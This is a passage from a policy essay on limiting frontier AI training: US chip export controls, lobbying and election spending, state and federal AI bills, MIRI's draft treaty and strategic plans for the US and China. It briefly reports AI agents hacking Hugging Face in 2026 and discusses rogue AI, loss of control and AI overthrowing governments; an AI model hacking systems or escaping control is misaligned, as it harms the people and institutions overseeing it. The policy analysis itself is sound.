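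The countries attacked were far weaker than their attackers and had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A lab or state enforcing a compute cap would also face the problem of rebuilding, but in countries that could do much more to resist. It could find a large data centre more easily than a small enrichment plant, at least until falling compute requirements make smaller sites sufficient.

### American controls on chips

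The United States already limits China's compute without China's consent. Since October 2022, it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. The rules also cover some goods made in other countries, so they have affected firms in Japan and the Netherlands even though those countries' governments did not fully agree with the policy.

These controls make the hardware for training large models scarcer in China without requiring China to stop training them, so they can have an effect even if the Chinese government never changes its policy. They also require very little force, because the United States and its allies control several essential parts of the supply chain, which gives them a power over exports that a lab doesn't have.

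The government has repeatedly had to extend the rules. It changed the performance thresholds for chips, then restricted many more Chinese companies and types of manufacturing equipment. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with the earlier limits, but the government banned it in April 2025. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay critical of the rules, officials saw the H20 as the last chokepoint in hardware because it is useful for running models after training.

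Smuggling weakens the controls. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. At the rate assumed earlier for an H100, 140,000 chips could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in under seven months. The number smuggled is very uncertain, and nobody knows how many of the chips ended up in one place, but smuggling on this scale would matter for any cap.

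Observers disagree about what the controls have achieved. The Cairo Review cites DeepSeek's models as proof that Chinese companies can develop advanced AI despite the controls. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew the opposite conclusion from DeepSeek, saying it might be a closer competitor if it had unlimited compute. Both could be right, since a company can build a good model with limited hardware and still fall behind because it lacks more. Clark is not neutral, because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and has campaigned for strict controls.

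A rough calculation gives a sense of the possible delay. If a country has k times less compute than its rival, and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor r each year, the country can match the rival's result after

t = log k / log r

years. The Korea Times figures of 75 and 15 per cent of world capacity make k equal to 5. With r = 3, the delay is about 18 months. With r = 60, the highest rate Barnett cites, it is less than five months. Export controls account for only part of this, because American companies also invest much more. If the controls alone had halved China's compute, they would be responsible for about eight months at the slower rate. The six-month American lead that Scher and colleagues estimate is in the same range. On these figures, the controls buy months rather than a lasting limit.

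The controls have also been expensive. The Cairo Review estimates the disruption to the chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars but does not break the figure down. China retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals and rare earths, and its companies now have more reason to develop their own chips. The Cairo Review also argues that the controls hinder an international agreement on AI safety. But contact had not ended by February 2025, when China presented its own network of AI safety organisations at a summit in Paris.

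American policy has been less steady than a cap would require. In May 2025, the Trump administration withdrew a Biden-era rule that would have controlled AI chip exports worldwide. In July it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again, three months after banning it. In December, Trump said he would also allow sales of the more powerful H200, with the government taking 25 per cent of the revenue. The United States made these changes without being defeated by China, because chip companies wanted the sales, the government wanted revenue and a trade deal, and officials disagreed about whether selling chips would keep China dependent on American technology or help it catch up.

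## How AI labs and advocates influence policy, and how often they succeed

In 2025, chip companies got American export rules relaxed by persuading officials who already had the power to change them. A lab that wants a compute cap could also try persuasion, and leave enforcement to a state that has police, courts and an army. It would have to win the argument against opponents of a cap, including other labs.

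### The channels

Legislators who want to regulate AI need definitions, thresholds and advice on what will work, so outside experts can shape a bill before the vote. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on frontier AI in 2024, he asked a group of academics for advice. Their report influenced the milder law he signed the following year.

Lobbyists try to persuade officials directly. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months before the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell H200 chips to China. Lobbying can also fail. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed a broad AI bill in Connecticut and then asked the governor to veto it, but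 he signed it.

Campaign money works less directly. In the United States, most of it goes through super PACs, political funds that may spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. They can help allies win and make other politicians afraid of becoming the next target. Public opinion also works through elections, since a politician who ignores a strong majority may lose votes.

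A demonstration of a dangerous capability can change officials' minds faster than arguments do. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to regulate AI lightly (AP, *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*, 2026). By early May, after Anthropic had previewed Mythos, the administration was considering a rule that would require developers to get government clearance before releasing some models. One of the president's economic advisers compared the rule to the approval of new medicines (National Law Review, *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*). The order Trump issued in June was much weaker than that proposal, since it kept the tests voluntary.

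Companies' voluntary promises can also become law. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which state the risks they consider intolerable and how they will avoid them. California's 2025 law made such frameworks compulsory for the largest developers. Such promises help legislators because companies can hardly call a rule unworkable after agreeing to follow it. But companies volunteer only for measures they find acceptable, which so far have mostly been tests, reports and audits.

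### How often lobbying changes policy

Famous cases of lobbying are a poor guide to how often it works, because journalists and researchers tend to pick the dramatic ones. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues instead sampled organisations at random from the reports that American lobbyists must file, so the most active were the most likely to appear. They asked a lobbyist at each organisation which federal issue he or she had worked on most recently, which produced 98 issues, from trade relations with China to the fees of clinical social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, identified 214 competing sides, and followed each issue for about four years.

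Sixty per cent of the campaigns failed to change policy. Resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure, and one of the best predictors of success was whether a side was defending the existing policy. Money may matter less than people expect because both sides often have plenty of it, according to a review by the Progressive Policy Institute. The review also quotes the book's finding that policy had changed on significantly more issues after four years than after two. When campaigns for change succeeded, the change was usually large.

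The 40 per cent figure can't be applied directly to a campaign for a compute cap, because many of the 98 issues were minor and a cap would be a major change with very rich opponents. In the same sample, business groups did best on the rare issues that nobody else contested. When they faced opposition, they were less likely than citizens' groups to get what they wanted. A lab that campaigned for a cap would face opposition, so it would have reason to seek allies outside the industry.

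### Whether public support is enough

Sixty-four per cent of Americans think AI is developing too fast, but political scientists disagree about how much such majorities matter. Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, examined 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes, asked between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. They estimated support among people at the middle of the income distribution and among affluent people at the 90th percentile. They measured the balance of interest groups as

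A = ln(F + 1) − ln(O + 1)

where F is the number of powerful groups in favour and O the number opposed, with groups that hold only a mild position counting as half. The logarithm makes the first ally the most valuable. Going from no supporters to one raises A by 0.69, while going from ten to eleven raises it by only 0.09.

Gilens and Page found that the opinions of average citizens, the opinions of affluent citizens and the positions of interest groups each predicted policy when tested separately. When they put all three into one model, the coefficient was 0.76 for affluent citizens, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for average citizens, which is indistinguishable from zero. They concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence. But the model explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in policy outcomes, so factors outside it account for most of that variation.

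Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, used a simulation to question whether Gilens and Page's model can show who causes policy to change. Gilens and Page disputed the criticism. The influence of middle-income and affluent Americans is also hard to separate because the two groups usually want the same things. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of both groups agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 98 times and the middle-income group 87 times. The government adopted 37 per cent of the proposals that only the affluent favoured and 26 per cent of those that only the middle-income group favoured. By the same figures, existing policy survived in 125 of the 185 cases, so opposing a change was a greater advantage than being affluent.

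In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, Enns (2026) criticises a method Gilens used earlier, which looked only at policies on which support among rich and poor differed by more than 10 percentage points. He argues that this produces Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that exists in each part of the data disappears or reverses in the combined data.

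| Group that is keener on the policies | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affluent | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Affluent | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| Poor | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Poor | 70% | 50% | 30% |

Policies are adopted more often when more of the poor support them, both among the policies that the affluent like better and among those that the poor like better. Combining all four rows gives an average adoption rate of 30 per cent whether 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the poor are in favour, so the poor seem to have no influence. However, a government that listened only to the affluent would produce the same figures. Enns accepts that such data cannot show which income group has more influence. He finds that policy does follow the preferences of the public as a whole, even after he accounts for interest groups.

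In *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated"*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) accepts the point about method but doubts that it changes the political conclusion much, because he thinks most people never took "no influence" literally. Gilens (2015) had stressed in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that ordinary citizens often get the policies they want because richer people want them too. None of this research measures the influence of the very rich. The affluent households in the data earned about $146,000 a year in 2012 prices, far less than the donors who now give tens of millions of dollars to AI campaigns.

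Broad public support for a cap would therefore probably help, especially if richer voters shared it. But many policies that both income groups favoured still failed.

### How few bills become law

Congress enacts only a few per cent of the bills introduced, although it folds parts of others into larger laws. States enact a larger share. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131, or about 12 per cent, became law. These rates cover everything from technical corrections to sweeping reforms, so a demanding bill has worse odds than the average.

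A federal bill normally has to get through a committee and a floor vote in each chamber and then past the president, and an opponent can stop it at any of these five stages. If it had a 60 per cent chance at each stage, its overall chance would be about 8 per cent. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that eleven AI bills cleared the House Science Committee in July 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

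In November 2026 the Democrats, who are generally keener on regulating AI, won both chambers of Congress. According to Lau and colleagues, the Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to support them. If Trump vetoed a bill, Congress could override him only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

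### What states and the European Union have passed

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, covered AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over 100 million dollars. It would have required their developers to write safety plans and to be able to shut the models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, supported it. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, dropped a proposed new regulator and narrowed the state's power to sue before harm occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, then cautiously supported the bill.

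Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which requires much less. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and they may not punish whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it that September.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law and lowered the fines. Illinois has since passed its own frontier safety law, SB 315.

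Other states have moved more slowly or retreated. A Utah legislator withdrew a similar bill in 2026 but plans to bring it back (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, but xAI and the federal Justice Department sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law that mainly requires notices. A privacy group complained that the new version removes many important safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

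The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator more power. In 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for letting developers of general-purpose models regulate themselves, but the final law imposed binding duties. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also make them restrict or withdraw a model in the European market, but the Act does not forbid a training run because of its size.

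| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Main requirements | Limit on training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Safety plans and the ability to shut models down | None |
| California SB 53 | Law since 2025 | Published frameworks and incident reports | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed in 2025 | Similar to SB 53 | None |
| EU AI Act | Commission can enforce it | Tests, documentation and incident reports | None |
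| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | Internal and external auditors | None |
| FRONTIER Act | In committee, under revision | Audits, risk plans and incident reports | None fixed, but officials could suspend development in an emergency |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | In committee | Federal approval of advanced systems | Pause on training at or above 10²⁵ operations |

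The safety laws that passed in California and New York require disclosure, and both became milder before a governor signed them. This fits the status quo advantage that Baumgartner and colleagues found. Failed bills can still be useful, since SB 53 grew out of the bill that Newsom vetoed.

### What Congress is considering

The bipartisan FRONTIER Act began as part of a draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published in June 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would have required the largest developers to hire licensed auditors every six months or face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

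The bill that followed in July covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk". The compute threshold only determines which developers the bill covers, so a developer that followed the rules could train a model of any size.

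The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes much closer to a compute cap. Independent senator Bernie Sanders and Democratic representative Greg Casar introduced it in September. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill would prohibit training, modifying or fine-tuning any system at or above 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. The department's head would adjust the threshold every year, which partly addresses falling compute requirements. The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently.

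The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety systems. Their employers did not join the endorsement. The newspaper thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress of the time. It should get more serious consideration under the Democrats, but it would still need Republican votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or a much larger majority to override his veto.

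### Attempts to override the states

The status quo advantage also helps supporters of regulation defend existing laws. In 2025 Republican leaders tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill, and Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn helped lead that effort. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed that December, as Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025) describes.

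Trump then issued an executive order that created a team of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the order's effect depended on lawsuits and pressure. Colorado's retreat suggests that pressure can work without a court victory, although the industry's own lawsuit also contributed.

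Obernolte and Trahan proposed that developers accept federal audits in exchange for a three-year ban on states regulating how companies build AI models. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that the trade union federation AFL-CIO objected. So did Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose president, Brad Carson, also co-founded a pro-regulation campaign fund. After the election, Trahan announced a revision that would let stricter state laws survive. It would also require companies to disclose and audit the use of AI to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to these changes by the end of November, so the stronger bill may have lost its main Republican supporter.

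### Election spending

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, backed by investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. Public First, which wants stricter rules, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

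NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than 63 million dollars and 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won. Leading the Future spent at least 54 million dollars, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided. Leading the Future had the higher success rate, 85 per cent against 59, but it had backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. A super PAC can raise its success rate by choosing likely winners, just as a state can by threatening only opponents who are likely to give in.

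The clearest contest was a Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent 8 million dollars opposing him and Public First spent 15 million supporting him, but he lost. OpenAI's employees protested strongly afterwards, and Brockman withdrew a planned donation of another 25 million dollars.

Both networks mostly kept out of the close races in November. An analysis by The Intercept, cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), found that they had spent 50.7 million dollars in the primaries and put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general elections. By then, AI money had become a liability. Two-thirds of voters said in an exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) describes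 Democrats who won by campaigning against the technology industry.

Helping a candidate win does not guarantee their support. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the winner of the Florida governor's race, who then supported state AI regulations that its donors opposed. Public First is more likely to have gained committed allies, since the candidates it helped elect to the House include Wiener and an author of Colorado's original law. However, they favour audits and transparency, which are much less restrictive than a limit on compute.

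### What the incidents and warnings of 2026 changed

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act and a bill that would require developers to keep a "kill switch" for shutting down advanced systems. The hack made both bills more urgent, but the main ideas in the FRONTIER Act were already in the June draft. The hack more clearly influenced the Stop Rogue AI Act, whose sponsors cited it when they announced the bill in September. Under that bill, a federal standards agency would work out how to identify and control AI agents.

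On 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower development of AI capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk agreed with him. Two days later Trump dismissed these calls and called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". The Republican speaker of the House said AI legislation could not be rushed.

At the end of the month, Trump and the heads of six technology companies nevertheless signed an accord on AI safety. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and mostly about measures such as internal and external auditors, though the accord left open the possibility of later regulation. It did not commit the companies to limiting training runs or the government to requiring such limits.

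These events changed the debate more than the law. More than two dozen members of the House joined a new caucus on AI safety, and a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all frontier AI development. By early December, Congress had not agreed on which proposals should become law. The study by Baumgartner and colleagues suggests that a few months is too short to judge a campaign, though it is a long time for anyone who expects dangerous AI within a year or two.

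### The comparison with gain-of-function research

Wentworth doubts that frightening events will lead to a ban on AI, because governments have not even banned gain-of-function research on viruses, despite having ideas for regulating it and alarming demonstrations of what it could do. Yudkowsky made the same argument when Critch proposed an emergency means of disabling AI hardware. He told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, because that should be far simpler.

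American policy has since moved some way towards a ban. The government had already paused funding for some gain-of-function research from 2014 to 2017. In May 2025 Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other "countries of concern", and paused federal funding for it in the United States until officials had written a new policy. The order did not ban privately funded work, but it told officials to propose ways to control it.

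Wentworth and Yudkowsky are still right that there is no worldwide ban, and the American order came more than five years after the COVID-19 pandemic began. But the order shows that a government can sharply restrict a field once enough of its leaders see it as a threat. Cutting funds was also easy because the government was paying for much of the research. It does not pay for most frontier AI, so to restrict it, the government would have to forbid companies to spend their own money.

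One participant in the online discussion replied that AI threatens states more directly than viruses do. Because states try to survive, the participant argued, a convincing demonstration that an AI could overthrow a government would alarm officials more than research that mainly endangers individuals. Another objected that COVID-19 had greatly strained the politics and economies of the United States and China, and that a deadlier disease could do far worse.

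The events of 2026 partly support the first participant. The Trump administration reacted to Mythos within weeks, and a summary of the Sanders and Casar bill defined superintelligence partly by its ability to overthrow the American government. But officials who see AI as a source of power may want to control it more than stop it. The Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, for example, was about getting more use out of Claude. A frightening demonstration could therefore lead to secret testing or a government project instead of a compute cap.

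A third participant suggested campaigning for a ban on gain-of-function research as practice for an AI ban. Advocates might learn from such a campaign how to win international restrictions on research, but they would learn little about how to defeat an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake.

### From a law to a limit that works

Advocates can win a law and still not get what they want. SB 53 lets California fine a developer that breaks its own safety framework, but the developer largely decides what the framework contains. A company could publish the required documents, comply fully with the law, and still train a larger model.

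Governments also fail to carry out their own decisions. Trump's order on state AI laws gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify the ones it considered onerous, but The National Law Review reported in 2026 that this review had stalled, along with related work at two other agencies. Companies can keep lobbying at this stage. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, for suspected chip smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department said it had followed proper procedure.

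The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would face similar difficulties. Its pause would last until the new department had enough staff and had written its rules, so a president who disliked the pause could appoint people to write weak rules quickly. The department could also raise the threshold at its yearly review. Even if the department did neither and every American company obeyed, the law would not cover about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity, which is in other countries.

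## Agreements and enforcement by several states

Limiting training outside the United States as well would require other states to pass their own laws, and somebody would have to deal with any that refused. Supporters of joint action disagree about how much force this would take and how large a lead the states in charge would need.

### Critch's pivotal process

Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that humanity has to change course, but he does not want a single lab to bring this about. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he calls the change a pivotal outcome. He distinguishes a pivotal act, in which one institution imposes the change, from a pivotal process, in which many states and companies each carry out part of it.

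His example is an "AI immune system", which would combine much better security across the internet with a network of devices to physically shut down equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI. One company might design the devices, others might build them, and each government could install them in its own territory. States could introduce a compute cap in a similar way, with chip-making countries tracking exports and countries with large data centres licensing training runs.

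Critch thinks a process would be safer than an act because the world would change piece by piece. A process would also avoid the alarm and recruitment problems he expects if a lab plans a pivotal act. He accepts that coordinating so many institutions would be hard, and he does not predict that they will succeed.

### Who would use force

Yudkowsky replied that somebody would still have to force the unwilling to comply. He asked who would run Critch's network, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He had chosen "burn all GPUs" as his example to be frank about how frightening a sufficient act would be. He thought Critch's proposal sounded milder only because it was vague about enforcement.

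Other readers raised practical problems. One asked what the system would do if it were based in the United States and detected a rogue AI in China or Russia, since a false alarm could lead to an attack on a nuclear power. Another thought that any software complex enough to recognise a rogue AI could probably be hacked.

Yudkowsky is right that a pivotal process still requires force, but states, rather than a lab, would use it. States already have armies and police, so no lab would have to acquire the power to defeat them. They could also publish the rule and the penalty in advance, so a government could avoid the penalty by complying. If the United States and China enforced a cap together, each would keep its nuclear deterrent, and neither would have to trust a new supreme power. A smaller country would notice less difference, because it could resist neither a dominant lab nor a joint American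 and Chinese demand.

### From pivotal acts to treaties

Yudkowsky now argues for enforcement by states. In a 2023 article in *Time*, he called for an international ban and wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He defended this position in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* in April 2026.

He argues there that lawful force differs from other violence because people can predict and avoid it. Someone who pays their taxes knows the police will not come for them. He wants a ban on further increases in AI capability to work the same way, with states collecting the specialised chips in a limited number of data centres under international supervision.

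The ban would have to apply everywhere, since a superintelligent system built in Iceland could kill people on the other side of the world. For the same reason, he thinks individuals who attacked AI companies would achieve nothing. If Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, Google would replace him, and if one company collapsed, others would buy the chips it had wanted. Stopping 5 per cent of AI research would slightly delay the catastrophe but would not save 5 per cent of the people.

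This reasoning does not rule out a pivotal act, because a pivotal act by definition stops everyone. Yudkowsky still believes that a solution must bind every developer, but he now looks to states to enforce it.

He also wants them to be blunt about it. If North Korea built an unmonitored data centre, he would have diplomats say that the data centre had terrified the United States and China, and that they would destroy it with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, because that would end badly for it. To warn against vague threats, he cites the view that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he took Britain's polite diplomatic language for weakness. Sechser's low success rates for threats are an imperfect guide to such a policy, because his data exclude deterrence, and announcing a penalty before anyone breaks the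 rule is deterrence. But demanding that North Korea close a data centre it had already built would be compellence, which his data do cover.

Other former supporters of pivotal acts have changed their minds. In an online discussion, one explained that he had mainly imagined using an aligned AI to copy human minds into computers, which did not require attacking anyone. He now thinks alignment is too difficult for this and prefers international bans and research into making people more capable. When a critic suggested that less consensual methods might be acceptable if the bans failed, the former supporter answered that by the time anyone was sure they had failed, it would probably be too late.

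This change of strategy came more from pessimism about alignment than from new confidence in governments. Scher and colleagues at MIRI acknowledge that the political will for the treaty they propose does not yet exist.

### How MIRI's draft agreement would work

The draft, from November 2025, puts an Executive Council in charge. The council would at first have only two members, the United States and China, and could act only when both agreed. A technical body would do the daily work. Its director could change a compute threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The director could therefore respond to falling compute requirements much faster than the European Union can.

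Each member would first have to place every cluster larger than 16 H100s in a declared facility and give the technical body a register of its chips, within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. Large private data centres could stay in place under their existing owners. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also limit yearly production to prevent any country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement.

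Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. They could use tamper-proof cameras, measure electricity use, and repeat some of the declared computations to see whether the results matched. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so a data centre restricted to slow cables could serve customers but not train large models. If inspectors could not verify how a facility was using its chips, the facility would have to switch them off.

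A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show the technical body its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from the United States and China would have to be present and approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The agreement would ban larger runs, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. It would also ban more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many of these are public, so nobody can withdraw them, but the agreement could stop people from improving them much.

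The limits on research would also cover the design of more efficient AI chips. The two leading countries could check compliance by interviewing researchers and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

### Where the draft could fail

Scher and colleagues chose the limit of 16 chips because a cluster that size would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. This is less than the five years estimated earlier because they assume faster, less precise arithmetic. At the same rate, 1,000 hidden chips would take about 12 days. Intelligence agencies can probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips, but Scher and colleagues are unsure about one with 1,000 and think finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

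The draft allows up to 20 special inspections of suspicious sites a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But the council must approve each one by consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Each country's intelligence agencies would still monitor the other country and take a refusal as a warning, which might be enough to reveal a violation but would not stop it.

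Members could use sanctions and export controls against a country outside the agreement. They could also offer it an incentive to join, because only members could own large numbers of AI chips. A violation by the United States or China would be much harder to punish, because the violator would have a veto on the council. The other country would have to rely on its own power, including the threat of sabotage.

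The draft therefore depends on the United States and China being much stronger together than everyone else, and on each remaining strong enough to deter the other, but no state needs a decisive strategic advantage. That balance would be difficult to keep if either country secretly got ahead.

Neither country would want to stop first, so Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, propose agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined. Both work at ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence but opposes an American ban on new data centres as unilateral disarmament. They add that a data-centre ban would not cover improvements in algorithms. By one estimate they cite, the cost of training a model like GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has fallen from about 43,000 dollars to 73.

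Scher and colleagues would also proceed in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. This is more realistic than signing the whole draft at once, but it takes longer. They warn that chips will spread and secret facilities may appear while governments wait.

They also admit that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but they consider this a smaller danger than the present course, in which one to ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence.

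### A coalition that bargains from a lead

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies first secure a clear lead in powerful AI, partly by keeping chips from its rivals. The coalition would then combine military superiority with an offer to share the benefits of AI, until even its strongest opponents were better off accepting the offer than competing.

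Anthropic's *2028* (2026) is a more detailed plan for gaining the lead. It calls on the United States to tighten its chip controls, close off Chinese companies' access to foreign data centres, and stop them from training their models on the outputs of American models. With these measures, American models could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, which would give the United States "significant leverage" to obtain Beijing's cooperation on AI governance, among other matters. Anthropic also argues that a close race would push companies to release models without enough testing and make governments reluctant to regulate.

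A lead of this size is plausible on some assumptions. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. The earlier formula for the delay, t = log k / log r, puts a country with an eleventh of its rival's compute about 26 months behind if compute requirements fall threefold a year, but only seven months behind if they fall 60-fold a year. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such controls, because they would weaken its Chinese competitors.

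Amodei's 2024 version comes close to relying on a decisive strategic advantage, since rivals would eventually face an opponent they could not hope to defeat. The 2026 paper, by contrast, describes a contest with no finish line and does not say the coalition must be able to dominate China. But if the coalition's lead were large enough to make China accept limits it would otherwise refuse, China would also have reason to fear that lead and to act before it grew, as in the model of preventive attack.

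The coalition would also need to keep training large models to stay ahead, so it could not accept a compute cap until it was ready to bargain. In 1946, the Soviet Union rejected a similar sequence in the Baruch Plan, under which it would have accepted controls while the United States still had its atomic bombs.

The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, raised a more basic objection to Amodei's strategy in 2024. He argued that nobody knows how to control an AI much more capable than people, so whoever wins the race to build one will lose control of it. He would restrict development to AI tools that people can control. His objection is strong against a race that ends in superintelligence. It is weaker if the coalition stops earlier and uses its lead to make AI safer, but then the plan depends on the leader slowing down.

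### Plans A to D

In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, Marsh sorts strategies under four labels according to who sets the pace of development. The project is a research group headed by Kokotajlo, and its staff use the same labels.

| Plan | Who sets the pace | How they gain time for alignment | Reliance on decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China, by agreement | Verified limits on training | None, as long as the agreement holds |
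| B | The American government | A lead of at least a year, which it then spends on alignment research | High, because domination is one way to end the race |
| C | Companies with some concern about alignment | Gathering compute to get ahead, then slowing down | Partial, because the leader needs a secure lead |
| D | Companies racing each other | Little, beyond the work of a few employees | None planned, though the winner might gain one |

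Plan B comes closest to a pivotal act by a state. The government would cooperate with willing AI projects and sabotage others, including Chinese ones. Marsh sees four ways for the race to end. The United States could impose its will on everyone, or it could hand control to AI systems that might be misaligned. China could escalate, possibly to a world war. The two countries could also make a deal, but by then years of chip production would have made it harder to verify. He thinks Plan A is by far the best plan but currently the least likely.

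He is unsure whether the United States should strengthen its position in the meantime. To see why, take an invented example in which a deal is worth 100 in total and each country will accept any share at least as good as what it expects from racing.

| Situation | Value of racing to the United States | Value of racing to China | American shares that both would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 20 | 50 to 80 |
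| The American lead grows at China's expense | 60 | 10 | 60 to 90 |
| Racing becomes safer for the United States only | 60 | 20 | 60 to 80 |

A larger American lead gives China more reason to make a deal, but it also leads the United States to demand more. If racing also becomes safer for the United States, fewer deals will appeal to both sides more than racing does. Amodei's strategy depends on China becoming more willing to make a deal. Marsh worries more that the American government will lose interest in one.

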